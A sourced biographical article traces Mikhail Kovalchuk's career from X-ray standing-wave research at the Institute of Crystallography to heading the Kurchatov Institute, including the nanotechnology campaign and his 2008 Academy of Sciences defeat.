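# Mikhail Kovalchuk: career from crystallography to president of the Kurchatov Institute

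## X-ray physicist at the Institute of Crystallography, 1964–1998

Mikhail Valentinovich Kovalchuk (born in Leningrad, now St Petersburg, on 21 September 1946) is a Russian X-ray physicist who has headed the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research centre, since 2005. He made his scientific career at the Institute of Crystallography in Moscow, where he worked on X-ray methods for studying the surface layers of crystals and became director in 1998.

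Crystallography is the study of how atoms are arranged in solids, and its main tool is X-ray diffraction. The atoms of a crystal lie in parallel planes a few ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and X-rays have wavelengths of about that size. Each plane reflects a very small part of an incoming beam. At most angles these weak reflections are out of step and cancel, but when the path from one plane to the next adds a whole number of wavelengths, they combine into a strong beam. This condition, known as Bragg's law, is 2d sin θ = nλ, where d is the distance between planes, θ is the angle between the beam and the planes, n is a whole number and λ is the wavelength. Crystallographers work out the positions of the atoms from the angles and strengths of the reflections. This is harder because a detector records the intensity of the reflected wave but not its phase, that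 is, where the crests fall.

The X-rays can come from a tube, in which electrons strike a metal target, or from a synchrotron light source, a ring of circulating electrons that emits X-rays many orders of magnitude brighter than a tube's.

Russia has also kept the Soviet system of academic degrees and titles, which matters in Kovalchuk's career. The candidate of sciences corresponds roughly to a PhD. According to Meduza's *Not your average academic integrity case* (2019), the doctor of sciences ranks one step above an American PhD, and in Soviet times a state body, the Higher Attestation Commission, had to confirm it. Membership in the Russian Academy of Sciences ranks above both degrees. Its members elect new colleagues as corresponding members or, at the higher rank, as full members, also called academicians. Kovalchuk is a corresponding member, according to *Koval'chuk Mikhail Valentinovich*,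 his entry in the Steklov Mathematical Institute's database Math-Net.Ru.

### From Leningrad to Moscow

Kovalchuk's father, a historian and professor, wrote several books on Leningrad during the Second World War, and his mother taught history at Leningrad State University for more than 30 years. These details come from *Mikhail Valentinovich Kovalchuk (On His 60th Birthday)* (2006), a tribute in the English edition of *Kristallografiya*, a journal he has edited since 2006. He told Vandenko in *Mikhail Kovalchuk*, an interview for the state news agency TASS, that he first meant to study art in the university's history department and gave free tours of the city. In 1964 he entered the physics faculty instead (the tribute gives 1965), specialised in X-ray physics and graduated in 1970.

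He left for Moscow straight away, because his wife came from there, and joined the Institute of Crystallography of the Soviet Academy of Sciences as a trainee researcher. His windowless workroom held an X-ray machine, a desk and a chair.

In a documentary for his 80th birthday, Kovalchuk recalled an offer to join one of two laboratories that did classical structure analysis (Zakharova, 2026, *Ковальчук рассказал, как начинал карьеру*, on the state news site Vesti). He said that he turned it down at once and built instruments, first a two-crystal and then a three-crystal spectrometer, using family connections at factories to get the parts made. Ilyukhin (2026), in *Физик Ковальчук рассказал о главном принципе своей жизни*, took from the same interview the life principle of doing what nobody has done before.

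The break was probably less sharp than that. According to the birthday tribute, Kovalchuk worked in the laboratory of Z. G. Pinsker, who was already familiar with the new subject. In 1978 Pinsker published a monograph on dynamical scattering, the theory of diffraction in perfect crystals. Kovalchuk's instruments depended on this theory.

### The three-crystal spectrometer

A perfect crystal reflects X-rays almost totally, but only over a range of angles 10 to 100 seconds of arc wide (a degree has 3,600). To trace what happens inside that range, an experimenter has to set the crystal to about a tenth of a second of arc, as Koval'chuk and Kohn (1986) explained in their review of the field, *X-ray standing waves*. V. G. Kohn, a theorist at the Kurchatov Institute, was Kovalchuk's regular co-author.

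The spectrometer reaches this accuracy by using crystals as filters. One or two crystals in front of the specimen reflect the X-ray beam, which removes rays whose direction or wavelength is slightly off. A precision turntable then turns the specimen in tiny steps through the angles at which it reflects, while a detector counts the reflected X-rays, producing a curve of intensity against angle. In another common arrangement, the third crystal is placed after the specimen and sorts the reflected rays by direction. Kovalchuk and four colleagues described the Institute's instrument in 1976.

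In 1978 Kovalchuk defended his candidate thesis on the three-crystal X-ray method and the perfection of thin crystal layers. Makers of semiconductor devices fire ions into a crystal, diffuse impurities into it or grow a film on top, and each process disturbs a layer between a fraction of a micrometre and several micrometres thick. If the atomic planes in that layer have a slightly different spacing from those in the rest of the crystal, they satisfy Bragg's law at a slightly different angle. This adds a shoulder or a ripple to the curve of reflected intensity against angle. The signal is slight, and a beam with an ordinary spread of angles would smear it out, so studying thin layers required the three-crystal method.

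The spectrometer still could not recover the phase, so different layers could give the same reflection curve. Koval'chuk and Kohn conceded that X-ray reflection data alone did not always determine a unique structure.

### How a standing wave locates atoms

Physicists get around this by using the atoms themselves as detectors. Where the incoming and reflected beams overlap, they interfere and form a standing wave, with alternating strong and weak layers of X-ray field parallel to the reflecting planes. In the simplest case, the layers have the same spacing as the planes. As the experimenter turns the crystal through the range of total reflection, the phase of the reflected wave changes by half a cycle, which shifts the layers by half a plane spacing.

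An atom absorbs X-rays in proportion to the intensity of the field at its position. It then emits an electron or fluoresces, giving off X-rays with an energy characteristic of its element. The electron or fluorescence count therefore rises when a strong layer of the field passes over the atoms and falls when a weak one does, and the atoms' position can be determined from the angle at which this happens.

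To put numbers on it, let the incoming wave have amplitude 1. If the crystal reflects a fraction R of the intensity, the reflected wave has amplitude √R. Adding the two waves and squaring gives the field at a single atom, and averaging over many atoms gives the yield:

Y = 1 + R + 2F√R cos(φ − 2πP)

Y is the yield of electrons or fluorescence relative to what the incoming beam alone would give. R is the reflectivity, between 0 and 1. φ is the phase of the reflected wave relative to the incoming one, and it goes from π to 0 as the crystal turns through the reflection. P, the coherent position, is the average height of the atoms above a lattice plane as a fraction of the plane spacing. F, the coherent fraction, measures how ordered the atoms are, from 0 if their heights are random to 1 if they all sit at the same height. *Theory and Applications of X-ray Standing Waves in Real Crystals* (Vartanyants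 and Kovalchuk, 2018) writes the interference of the two waves in the same way but counts the phase in the opposite direction.

In the ideal case R = F = 1, and the formula simplifies to Y = 2 + 2 cos(φ − 2πP). For an atom on a lattice plane (P = 0), Y rises from 2 + 2 cos π = 0 to 2 + 2 cos 0 = 4 as φ goes from π to 0. For an atom halfway between planes (P = 0.5), Y falls from 4 to 0.

| Position of the atoms | φ = π | φ = π/2 | φ = 0 |
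|---|---|---|---|
| On a lattice plane (P = 0) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| A quarter of the way up (P = 0.25) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Halfway between planes (P = 0.5) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Random heights (F = 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Measuring only the reflected beam would not distinguish these cases, since R stays at 1 throughout. The method is useful because the yield retains the phase information that the reflected intensity loses. Real layers fall between the extremes. With F = 0.5 and P = 0, for instance, the yield rises only from 1 to 3, so the size of the change gives the degree of order and the shape of the curve gives the position. Koval'chuk and Kohn estimated that a measurement accurate to one per cent can reveal a displacement of a few thousandths of the plane spacing.

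Cowan, Golovchenko and Robbins had done almost exactly this experiment in 1980, with a single layer of bromine atoms on silicon. They found a coherent fraction of 30 per cent and a height of 1.73 ± 0.07 ångströms, which matches the length of the silicon-bromine bond.

### What Kovalchuk added

Kovalchuk did not invent the method. In 1962 the American physicist Boris Batterman, then at Bell Labs, measured the fluorescence of a germanium crystal while turning it through a reflection. According to *Boris W. Batterman (1930–2010)* (2011), an obituary in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, he was the first to verify that standing waves exist when the reflected beam leaves through the face the X-rays entered. Kovalchuk and Kohn were slightly more reserved about the 1962 result, writing that the fluorescence curve looked mostly like an inverted reflection curve, with only weak traces of the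 standing wave at its edges.

They blamed extinction. During total reflection, X-rays reach only a few micrometres into the crystal, while fluorescence can escape from much deeper. As the crystal enters the reflection, the number of atoms contributing to the count therefore falls by a factor of several tens, and this drop hides the interference. The solution is to collect a signal from a layer thinner than the depth the X-rays reach. Batterman took a step towards this in 1969 with a paper on locating foreign atoms by their fluorescence. In 1974 Golovchenko, Batterman and Brown placed arsenic atoms just under the surface of silicon and obtained a clear standing-wave curve, which also showed that the arsenic had taken the place of silicon atoms in the crystal.

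Measuring electrons is another solution, because they escape only from the top fraction of a micrometre. Here too others preceded Kovalchuk. Shchemelev, Kruglov and Efimov made the first such measurements, at Leningrad University in the early 1970s, about when he was leaving it. His name is not on the papers that he and Kohn later cited for the discovery. By 1975 Kruglov and Shchemelev had also extended the measurements from perfect crystals to disturbed layers.

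Kovalchuk made the electron measurements easier and more informative. Air stops photoelectrons within a short distance, so the Leningrad group had put its entire spectrometer, including the X-ray tube, in a vacuum. In 1980 Hertel, Kovalchuk and two colleagues published a simpler arrangement, adapted from another branch of spectroscopy, in which the crystal sits inside a gas counter. X-rays pass through the gas (nine parts helium to one part methane) almost without effect, but each electron from the crystal ionises it and produces an electrical pulse. The counter fits on any X-ray spectrometer.

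It also sorts electrons roughly by energy, to within 16 to 20 per cent. Electrons lose energy as they leave the crystal, so slower ones have on average come from deeper. By comparing the curves for different energies, Kovalchuk and his colleagues could examine a layer at different depths without etching it away. Japanese physicists had already sorted electrons this way, using a vacuum instrument on perfect crystals. The Moscow institute applied the idea to disturbed layers.

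In 1984 Kovalchuk tested the principle with Bedzyk and Materlik, using synchrotron X-rays on perfect silicon. They compared electrons that had lost no energy with others that had lost 2.5 and 5 kiloelectronvolts, and found that the average escape depth increased with the energy loss, as theory predicted. In a second paper, on gallium arsenide, the three measured a shift of a few hundredths of an ångström in the reflecting planes as they changed the X-ray energy. Both studies appeared in *Physical Review B*, a leading American journal.

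He also worked with Kohn on the calculations. A disturbed layer changes the curves for both electrons and reflected X-rays, and in 1981 the two published a program that let them fit both curves together, which narrows the range of structures that could explain the data. In *Localization of impure atoms in the monocrystal content*, Kazimirov, Koval'chuk and Kohn (1987) studied foreign atoms inside a crystal. The method suits semiconductor films because small errors in spacing add up over a film. If the planes in a layer one micrometre thick sit closer together by one part in ten thousand, the surface ends up a whole ångström out of place. In *X-Ray Standing Waves in the Study of Crystals and Surface Layers*, Kovalchuk and Kohn measured electrons from a silicon film containing boron and germanium and detected that its surface had moved.

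### The doctorate and his standing

Kovalchuk included this work in the doctoral thesis he defended in 1988, on using standing X-ray waves to study semiconductor layers near the surface. In the 2026 documentary he summed it up by saying that he had taken deeply penetrating X-rays and turned them into a means of studying surfaces. He had been more generous in his 1986 review, giving due credit to Golovchenko, Cowan and their colleagues in America, who had a good claim to the same achievement. Kovalchuk was one of several physicists who turned a laboratory demonstration into a working tool, and he specialized in electrons from disturbed layers.

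Kovalchuk received the doctorate, but by his own account it made him enemies. He told Vandenko that people wrote slanderous letters and false reviews and tried to put pressure on the Higher Attestation Commission. In the documentary he added that there had been moves to expel him from the Communist Party, and that letter-writers accused him of travelling abroad to sell secrets. He named nobody, and did not say when the Party affair took place or how it ended. State media published both accounts, and neither Vandenko nor Zakharova quotes a second witness. His papers with Materlik, who worked at the Hamburg synchrotron, do confirm that he had foreign contacts.

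Independent judgements of Kovalchuk as a scientist are scarce. President Vladimir Putin wrote in a birthday telegram that Kovalchuk's fundamental works underlie a number of promising fields of physics (Mironov, 2026, *Президент России отметил вклад Ковальчука в технологический суверенитет РФ*), but a congratulatory telegram is not a scientific assessment. Molodkin, Shpak and colleagues, including Kovalchuk himself, call the 1986 review a "classic paper" in *Multiparametric crystallography using the diversity of multiple scattering patterns* (2011).

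Citations are a better guide. UFN's *Mikhail V. Kovalchuk*, his author page at the Russian physics journal *Uspekhi Fizicheskikh Nauk*, lists 131 citations for his papers there. The 1986 review accounts for 91 of them, and none of the other papers has more than 13. These figures leave out his work in other journals, including the papers with Bedzyk and Materlik. Recent articles that cite Koval'chuk and Kohn come largely from Russian journals, and several appeared in the one he edits. The citations suggest a respected specialist with one widely used review, well short of the founder of fields described in Putin's telegram. Batterman's obituarists wrote in 2011 that almost every synchrotron X-ray source had a facility for the method itself.

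By then, synchrotrons had also changed Kovalchuk's work. Their brightness cut some standing-wave experiments from tens of hours to tens of minutes. At the Institute he founded and led a laboratory for X-ray optics and synchrotron radiation, and in the 1990s he ran experiments at several European synchrotrons and worked for periods in the United States and Italy. He said in the documentary that he needed a powerful source of X-rays to continue what he had started. He was still looking abroad for beam time when the Soviet system that had funded his instruments collapsed.

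## Institute director, science adviser and head of the Kurchatov Institute, 1998–2010

Kovalchuk became director of the Institute of Crystallography in 1998, after 28 years there. By his own account, the institute was in very poor condition. In the 2026 documentary, as Zakharova reported, he recalled that it had no water and that the first letter he received as director offered him second-hand goods from America, in sacks, at 2 or 8 dollars a kilogram.

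The institute had about 500 employees. He told Vandenko that he learned there to leave paperwork to his deputies and set strategy and priorities himself. He turned the institute towards nanomaterials, whose structural details measure billionths of a metre, and towards crystals of proteins and other biological molecules.

Studying very thin films or protein crystals requires strong X-rays. A film a few atoms thick contains too little material to scatter much of the beam. A protein crystal contains more, but its unit cell, the smallest block that repeats through the crystal, is very large. Kovalchuk told Vandenko that a unit cell has eight atoms in silicon and hundreds of thousands in a protein crystal. The scattered X-rays therefore spread over many reflections, each of them faint.

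### The Kurchatov synchrotron

A synchrotron can supply such X-rays because electrons radiate when magnets bend their path. Electrons moving at nearly the speed of light emit this radiation forward in a cone with a half-angle of about 1/γ radians, where γ is the electron's energy divided by its energy at rest. Electrons in the Kurchatov Institute's main ring have an energy of 2,500 megaelectronvolts, compared with 0.511 at rest, so γ is about 4,900 and the half-angle is about 42 seconds of arc. An X-ray tube radiates in all directions, so Kovalchuk's perfect crystals, which reflect only over a very narrow range of angles, reflect almost none of its output.

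The electrons' energy also sets the wavelength. Kovalchuk and two co-authors gave the formula in Priroda's *К 70-летию Национального исследовательского центра «Курчатовский институт»* (2013), an anniversary issue of a popular science magazine. Half of the radiated power lies above the critical wavelength and half below it:

λ = 4πR / 3γ³

R is the radius of the bend. Because γ is cubed, a modest increase in energy shortens the wavelength a great deal. The institute's small ring, at 450 megaelectronvolts, has a critical wavelength of 61 ångströms, far too long for locating atoms. The main ring has a critical wavelength of 1.75 ångströms, roughly the distance between neighbouring atoms.

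The main ring was built before Kovalchuk became director. In 1978 Anatoly Aleksandrov, then head of the Kurchatov Institute, and Alexander Skrinsky, director of the nuclear physics institute in Novosibirsk, agreed to build the first Soviet synchrotron meant purely as a light source. Skrinsky's institute made the accelerators. The economic crisis slowed the work, and the ring, 124 metres in circumference, first held electrons at full energy in 1994. It still lacked most of its beamlines (the pipes and optics that carry X-rays out of the ring) and the experimental stations at their ends.

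Kovalchuk has given different accounts of how he joined the synchrotron project. In 2016 he told Vandenko that Evgeny Velikhov, the plasma physicist who led the Kurchatov Institute, had invited him to head it, and that he agreed because it was his field. In the documentary he said that he had proposed the synchrotron to Velikhov and then worked on it part-time. In 2021 he told TASS that "we" had completed the unfinished facility and launched it. He cannot have proposed the ring itself, which had been storing electrons for years, but he may well have proposed finishing it as an X-ray laboratory. According to a 2018 supplement to the newspaper Kommersant, his laboratory at the Institute of Crystallography took an active part in the construction from the mid-1980s.

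Vladimir Putin, who had been prime minister for less than two months, opened the synchrotron source on 1 October 1999. According to the Kurchatov Institute's *History*, he told the press that without support for fundamental research there would be "no future for our country". According to the same history, Kovalchuk headed a new Institute of Synchrotron Research, set up that year inside the Kurchatov Institute to equip the ring with beamlines. His official biography on the portal Scientific Russia also dates his appointment to 1999.

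Kovalchuk gave Vandenko a more modest account, saying that he stood in the back rows with other employees, had taken no part in preparing the event and was not yet among the institute's heads. Both versions can be true, since running a new beamline unit would not have made him a head of the Kurchatov Institute, and neither institutional account gives the month of his appointment. But he was answering a question about how he came to know the president, and in his telling the first encounter was too slight to explain his later rise.

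The opening was largely ceremonial. The main ring gave experimenters 113 hours of beam in 2000, less than five days. The total rose to 764 hours in 2002 and 1,600 in 2004. These figures come from *The Development of Synchrotron Radiation Source of NRC "Kurchatov Institute"* (Korchuganov, Belkov and colleagues, 2012), a paper by the machine's staff, including Kovalchuk.

Thirteen stations were in various stages of readiness by 2000–2002, ten on the main ring and three on the small one. The Institute of Crystallography made more than half of them or supplied their most critical parts, such as the monochromators that select a single wavelength and the goniometers that turn the specimen. One station was for protein crystals, and another made medical images from the slight bending of X-rays in tissue. A station for precision optics ran three-crystal and standing-wave experiments, the methods on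 which Kovalchuk had written his two theses. In 2003 he became director of an enlarged Kurchatov Centre for Synchrotron Radiation and Nanotechnology, and in 2006 he shared a government prize for the project.

Kovalchuk had rescued a useful national facility, but it did not put Russia back among the leaders in synchrotron research. The source was already dated by international standards when Putin opened it. It was a second-generation synchrotron, which gets most of its X-rays from the magnets that bend the beam. By 1999 several countries had third-generation rings, designed around undulators, rows of magnets that make the electrons weave from side to side and give far brighter X-rays. Slides from the Budker Institute of Nuclear Physics, the Novosibirsk institute that built the Kurchatov ring, describe a sharp decline in Russian synchrotron research after the opening and link it to these new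 machines abroad.

### Secretary of the president's science council

President Putin created a Council on Science and High Technology on 8 November 2001. Kovalchuk was its scientific secretary until 2012, during which time the council changed its name twice. The president chairs the council. According to Scientific Russia's *Presidential Council on Science and Education*, it proposes priorities for science and education policy, keeps him informed about research in Russia and abroad, examines draft laws on his behalf and makes proposals on the state prizes.

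The secretary of a Russian presidential council ordinarily drafts the work plan and agenda and assembles the papers for each meeting. The post carries no decision-making power, and the president can ignore the council's advice, but it gives the secretary more access than ordinary members have. They see the president when the council meets, while the secretary also deals with the president's staff between meetings and can influence which questions come up. Kovalchuk also sat on the presidential commission for modernisation and the state commission on high technology, according to his profile at the Russian International Affairs Council. Few other directors of 500-person institutes held comparable positions.

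### Director of the Kurchatov Institute

The Kurchatov Institute began in 1943 as Laboratory No. 2 of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, set up to develop an atomic bomb. Its founder, Igor Kurchatov, and his colleagues built F-1, the first nuclear reactor in Eurasia. The institute later developed the first tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber for fusion research, and was central to creating the Soviet nuclear fleet. It now reports directly to the government and belongs to neither the Academy nor a ministry, so its director does not depend on the votes of academicians.

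In 2005 Velikhov proposed that Kovalchuk become director of the Kurchatov Institute. Kovalchuk told Vandenko that he refused at first because he was not sure he would cope, but that Velikhov persuaded him. Kovalchuk took office that February and kept his post at the Institute of Crystallography.

Kovalchuk remembered a cold reception. He said the institute was not in its best condition, and that some of the staff had adapted quite well to the market conditions of the 1990s and feared change. They regularly complained to the newspaper *Pravda*, the prosecutor's office and the presidential administration. This is Kovalchuk's own account, and Vandenko quotes none of the complaints. Nuclear physicists may also have worried that an X-ray crystallographer who also ran another institute would favour his own subjects. Over the next five years he did put synchrotron research, nanotechnology and biology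 at the centre of the institute's expansion.

His official biography overstates the appointment by calling him the founder and first director of the Kurchatov Institute as a "Russian Scientific Center". The same page dates that status to 1991, before his appointment.

### The nanotechnology campaign

Nanotechnology is the making and handling of structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre, or ten ångströms). Kovalchuk had spent his career measuring layers on this scale, and in early 2007 his institute won the tender to coordinate Russian work in the field.

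On 18 April 2007 Putin held a meeting on nanotechnology at the institute with First Deputy Prime Minister Sergei Ivanov and the science minister, Andrei Fursenko. Putin said that the state was ready to invest heavily if the work produced practical results, and that nanotechnology would lay the groundwork for new weapons, as Oneindia (2007) reported. Fursenko mentioned $63.8 million for research that year. According to IOL's *Putin promotes nanotechnology in Russia* (2007), Putin also argued that Russia had grown rich on energy exports and could now afford to diversify into science.

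Eight days later, in an address on 26 April, Putin announced a much larger sum, 180 billion rubles (about 7 billion dollars) over four years. *Russian Science* (2007), a confidential US Embassy Moscow cable that later leaked, breaks the figure down. A new state corporation would get 130 billion rubles, 100 billion of it from the Stabilisation Fund, the government's reserve of oil money. The other 50 billion would go to nanotechnology outside the corporation. The total works out at about 1.75 billion dollars a year, close to the 1.8 billion that, according to the embassy, President George W. Bush had requested for the well-established American programme for 2008.

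Kovalchuk's deputy, Oleg Naraikin, told the diplomats that he and his colleagues had anticipated both the sum and the scope. He said more than 150 projects were waiting for money. The Kurchatov Institute would set the scientific criteria and judge the proposals, but would not manage the funds. Kovalchuk therefore helped run the council that advised the president on priorities and headed the institute that would pick projects under the largest of them. The embassy expected the institute itself to receive a windfall.

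Kovalchuk told Vandenko that many academics protested against the plans, and that those who had argued loudest that nanotechnology was a hoax later became its most ardent advocates. He did not name them. The critics quoted at the time mostly worried instead about whether Russia could spend the money well. Embassy staff who had attended a national nanotechnology conference in Nizhny Novgorod that March judged that few institutes had the equipment or the experts. Ivanov conceded that Russia had no system for training specialists.

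Researchers had similar doubts. Kirill Gogolinsky, who worked at an institute near Moscow, compared the field to a car, whose wheels, chassis and engine must work together before fuel is any use. His remark appears in a press report reprinted in *Российская наука и мир* (2008), a digest of foreign coverage of Russian science. Scientists at a debate covered by Vechnaya Molodost (2008) criticised the state for setting no clear goals. State funding for science had doubled in eight to ten years, yet Russia's share of world high-tech markets was still only 0.3 per cent.

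Stulberg (2008), in *Russia and the Nanotechnology Revolution*, criticized the Kurchatov Institute's role more pointedly, arguing that advances in nanotechnology depend on exchange among many research groups of different sizes and fields. Russia had inherited closed, secretive institutes that each kept to one sector, and it had now made a nuclear one the gatekeeper. Stulberg also expected the state corporation Rosnanotekh to neglect research with no predictable profit. Its first investment fits that expectation, putting 8.66 million euros into making precision lenses with a positioning device that its inventor's company was already producing.

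The synchrotron, at least, benefited from the campaign. Between 2007 and 2009 builders enlarged its experimental hall from 950 to 4,850 square metres, and engineers installed a superconducting wiggler, a row of strong magnets that extends the ring's output to much shorter wavelengths. Beam time fell during the work, from 2,035 hours in 2006 to 1,437 in 2008, then rose to 2,440 in 2010. These improvements are evidence that Kovalchuk could turn political support into working equipment, but they do not address Stulberg's objection to one institute judging everyone else's proposals.

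Kovalchuk also discussed the subject on television. An interview for the Culture channel led to ten programmes and then a long-running series, *Stories from the Future*. He moved the series from Channel One to Channel Five because, he told Vandenko, one should not popularise science at half past one in the morning.

### The X-ray laser in Hamburg

The April meeting also dealt with Russia's entry into the European X-ray Free-Electron Laser (European XFEL), planned for Hamburg. In a synchrotron, the electrons radiate independently, so the intensity grows in proportion to their number, N. A free-electron laser sends them through a very long undulator, where their own radiation pushes them into thin slices one wavelength apart. The electrons in these slices then radiate in step, so the intensity grows roughly as N². The flashes last femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), short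 enough to image atoms during a chemical reaction.

Kovalchuk wrote in Priroda that the Kurchatov Institute had initiated Russia's participation in the project, and that the government had made the institute scientific coordinator for the Russian side. He called Russia's role "key". The project was in his own field, and he had old contacts in Hamburg. In June 2008 his institute signed an agreement with the European synchrotron in Grenoble on joint research and exchanges of scientists.

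### NBICS

Kovalchuk regarded nanotechnology as an intermediate step towards NBICS, his programme for merging the nano-, bio-, information, cognitive and socio-humanitarian sciences. In *Priroda* he explained how each part builds on the one before. Nanotechnology assembles a material atom by atom. Biotechnology adds organic components, giving a hybrid such as a semiconductor with a biological sensor. Information technology lets the device process its measurements as well as record them. Cognitive science, the study of the mind and brain, is then supposed to supply algorithms that "animate" the system. Finally, the humanities and social sciences are included, for instance, to study how people make decisions and work with machines.

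He told Vandenko that the designers of the first computers knew the brain was the better machine but built with silicon because they had no means of examining anything so complex. Synchrotrons, neutron beams, magnetic resonance and supercomputers had since revealed the structure of living matter, he argued, so engineers could now combine it with microelectronics. He also argued that existing machines consumed so much energy that no natural process could power them, and that industry needed devices that ran on far less, as living things do. He later called these "nature-like technologies".

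The first half of the argument is sound, and protein crystallography is a good example of it, but it is far from enough to support the second half. A map of the atoms in a protein is not close to a design for a machine that works on the same principles, and Kovalchuk did not estimate how long it would take to get from one to the other or what it would cost.

The idea also had an American precedent. *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge for the US National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department, proposed merging the same first four fields under the name NBIC. Its main aim was to extend people's physical and mental abilities. Kovalchuk's stated aim was to rebuild industry so that it no longer exhausts natural resources, and he added the humanities as a fifth field.

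Vandenko suggested to him that he had taken up an abandoned American idea and presented it as new. Kovalchuk replied that he had learned of the American concept only after he began studying the subject himself, and that Americans at a 2006 conference in Switzerland told him they were moving in about the same direction. He claimed no authorship and said that science develops by its own logic. Nobody can now check what he knew before 2006, when the American report was already four years old. But he opened his centre in 2009, so by his own dates he knew of the precedent when he adopted the name. The Americans introduced NBIC first, and Kovalchuk added the fifth letter, the argument from energy and an institution for these fields.

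Kovalchuk built the Kurchatov NBICS Centre around the synchrotron, a research reactor called IR-8 and a supercomputer, and added departments for molecular biology, protein crystallography, robotics and cognitive research. Having X-rays from the synchrotron and neutrons from the reactor on one site is an advantage. X-rays scatter from an atom's electrons, so they barely reveal hydrogen, which has only one, while neutrons scatter from nuclei and can be used to locate it. Few places in the world, Grenoble among them, offer both. The synchrotron took users from all over Russia, though most came from the NBICS Centre.

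To train staff, Kovalchuk founded a department of nanosystem physics at Moscow State University in 2005. In 2009 he set up a faculty of nano-, bio-, information and cognitive technologies at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and became its dean. Its students studied and worked at the Kurchatov centre. He described the faculty as the only one of its kind in the world.

### The first national research centre

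The government was meanwhile giving the Kurchatov Institute a new legal form. In April 2008, in the last weeks of Putin's second term, a pilot project began to make it Russia's first National Research Centre (NRC). On 30 September 2009, Putin's successor, Dmitry Medvedev, expanded the project to a group of institutes led by the Kurchatov Institute.

Three institutes were to join the centre: the Institute for High Energy Physics, the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics, and the Petersburg Nuclear Physics Institute at Gatchina, which had belonged to the Academy of Sciences. Their joint programme gave priority to large machines. The centre would design new ones, modernise those worth keeping and dismantle obsolete ones, which Kovalchuk said Russia had never done before. The Gatchina institute had an unfinished reactor, PIK, which he expected to become the most modern research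 neutron source in the world.

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the law on the National Research Centre in July 2010. On 31 December the government appointed Kovalchuk the centre's first director. He was still director of the Institute of Crystallography and needed the Academy's consent to keep that post.

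## Defeats in the Academy of Sciences and the reform of 2013

The Academy's members rejected Kovalchuk's candidacy for full membership in May 2008. In 2013 they refused to keep him as director of the Institute of Crystallography, and within weeks the government announced a law taking the institutes away from the Academy. Some critics saw the law as revenge.

### How the Academy elects

The Academy groups its members into departments by broad subject and divides the departments into sections. A candidate first needs the votes of specialists in his own section and department. The general meeting, which includes members from every field, then votes on the candidates by secret ballot. The 2008 general meeting ran from 26 May to 2 June, and its official programme set aside the first two days for the departments.

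In the final ballot in 1992, a candidate needed votes from two-thirds of the members officially taking part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Science Group Excludes Jews, Minorities*. That total included members who did not vote, so not voting hurt a candidate as much as voting against him. That year 304 members took part but only 260 voted, which meant a candidate needed 203 votes, or 78 per cent of those cast. The Academy adopted a new charter in 2007, so Kovalchuk may have faced a different threshold.

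### The quarrel over the charter

The government cared who led the Academy because the Academy ran about 400 institutes on a budget of around 2 billion dollars, most of it federal money, and controlled a great deal of valuable property. Laws that came into force in late 2006 required Russia's president to approve both the Academy's charter and its choice of president, according to Physics Today's *Russian academy of sciences weathers round of attacks* (2007).

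An anonymous draft charter, which scientists generally took to be the government's, went much further. It would have made the Presidium, the Academy's governing group of academicians, answer to a board of trustees and a supervising council. Government appointees would have filled the council and most of the board, and the two bodies would have controlled senior appointments, funding and research directions. In March 2007 the general meeting rejected this draft and adopted its own, conceding only that Russia's president must approve the Academy's president.

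The Academy's vice-president, Valery Kozlov, called the government's plan "simply an attempt to seize control of our finances and property" (Holdsworth 2007, *Putin wants control of Russian scientists*). Dmitry Livanov, then deputy minister for education and science, answered that the government supplied the money and the buildings and naturally wanted a say in the results. He told Physics Today that if the Academy would not compromise, it would become a community of experts like the American National Academy of Sciences, and the government would take over its institutes. He left the ministry soon afterwards but returned as minister and presented the law of 2013.

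### An acting vice-president

Kovalchuk had been a corresponding member since 26 May 2000. On 26 June 2007, three months after the charter vote, the Presidium appointed him acting vice-president for nanotechnology. US Embassy Moscow (2007) gave two reasons in another confidential cable why he could only be "acting". First, only a general meeting could elect officers, and the next one was due in spring 2008. This also applied to Anatoly Grigoriev, a specialist in space medicine whom the Presidium made acting vice-president the same day. Second, the charter reserved the regular post for full members (academicians). Grigoriev already was one, but Kovalchuk had to win election as an academician first unless the Academy changed its charter.

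Many in the Academy and the press saw his appointment as a compromise with the ministry: the Academy accepted a man close to the government and gained access to the nanotechnology money. Yury Ryzhov, an academician, told the embassy that the appointment "has nothing to do with science" and was part of a plan to bring the Academy under bureaucratic control. A second contact there disagreed, because she thought the Academy needed someone to cover the new field and Kovalchuk was a good candidate, though she too said the choice asserted the government's supremacy.

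The embassy's cable described Kovalchuk as administering the 130-billion-ruble budget, but his deputy had told the same embassy that the Kurchatov Institute would not manage the funds. The cable is a better source for his views. At a meeting that April, he had sided with those who felt that the Academy's older generation had abused its position and stayed too long. The diplomats concluded that this group welcomed government intervention, and called Kovalchuk "a ready instrument of government action".

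### The vote of May 2008

Kovalchuk told Vandenko that his section and department had backed his candidacy for full membership almost unanimously, by secret ballot. The general meeting then rejected him. *Putin Overhaul of Science Risks Final Blow to Soviet-Era Machine* (Staley, Meyer and Kravchenko, 2014) also reports the defeat, but neither it nor Vandenko gives the number of votes.

By his account, the general meeting was only meant to confirm the specialists' decision, but hundreds of people from other fields, who knew nothing of his research and had never criticised him openly, voted him down. He argued that this could not have happened without an organised effort, including a "frenzied campaign" in parts of the media. He said that someone had apparently decided he wanted the Academy's presidency, and that the Academy's rebels had believed a smear against him and his brother.

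Mikhail's younger brother, Yury Kovalchuk, also trained as a physicist and holds a doctorate, but he went into business and became head of the private Bank Rossiya. Staley and colleagues describe him as a billionaire close to Putin. When Vandenko pressed Mikhail about him, Mikhail said that his brother had long lived his own life and could answer for his own friends. Neither Staley and colleagues nor Stanovaya, in *Reform of the Russian Academy of Sciences*, cites a case in which Yury obtained a post for Mikhail, though the connection gave Mikhail a plausible route to the president outside official channels and made it easy to believe that he owed his rise to the Kremlin. Mikhail says that Velikhov proposed him for the Kurchatov Institute.

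His complaint about voters from other fields is weak, since every candidate faced the same general meeting. Its members could also have formed an opinion of him without a campaign, because he had been acting vice-president for 11 months. A chemist or historian could object to him in that role without knowing his research on standing waves. He named no organisers or newspapers. Still, a secret ballot does not rule out an organised effort, and the embassy had noticed the heavy press attention to his appointment a year earlier.

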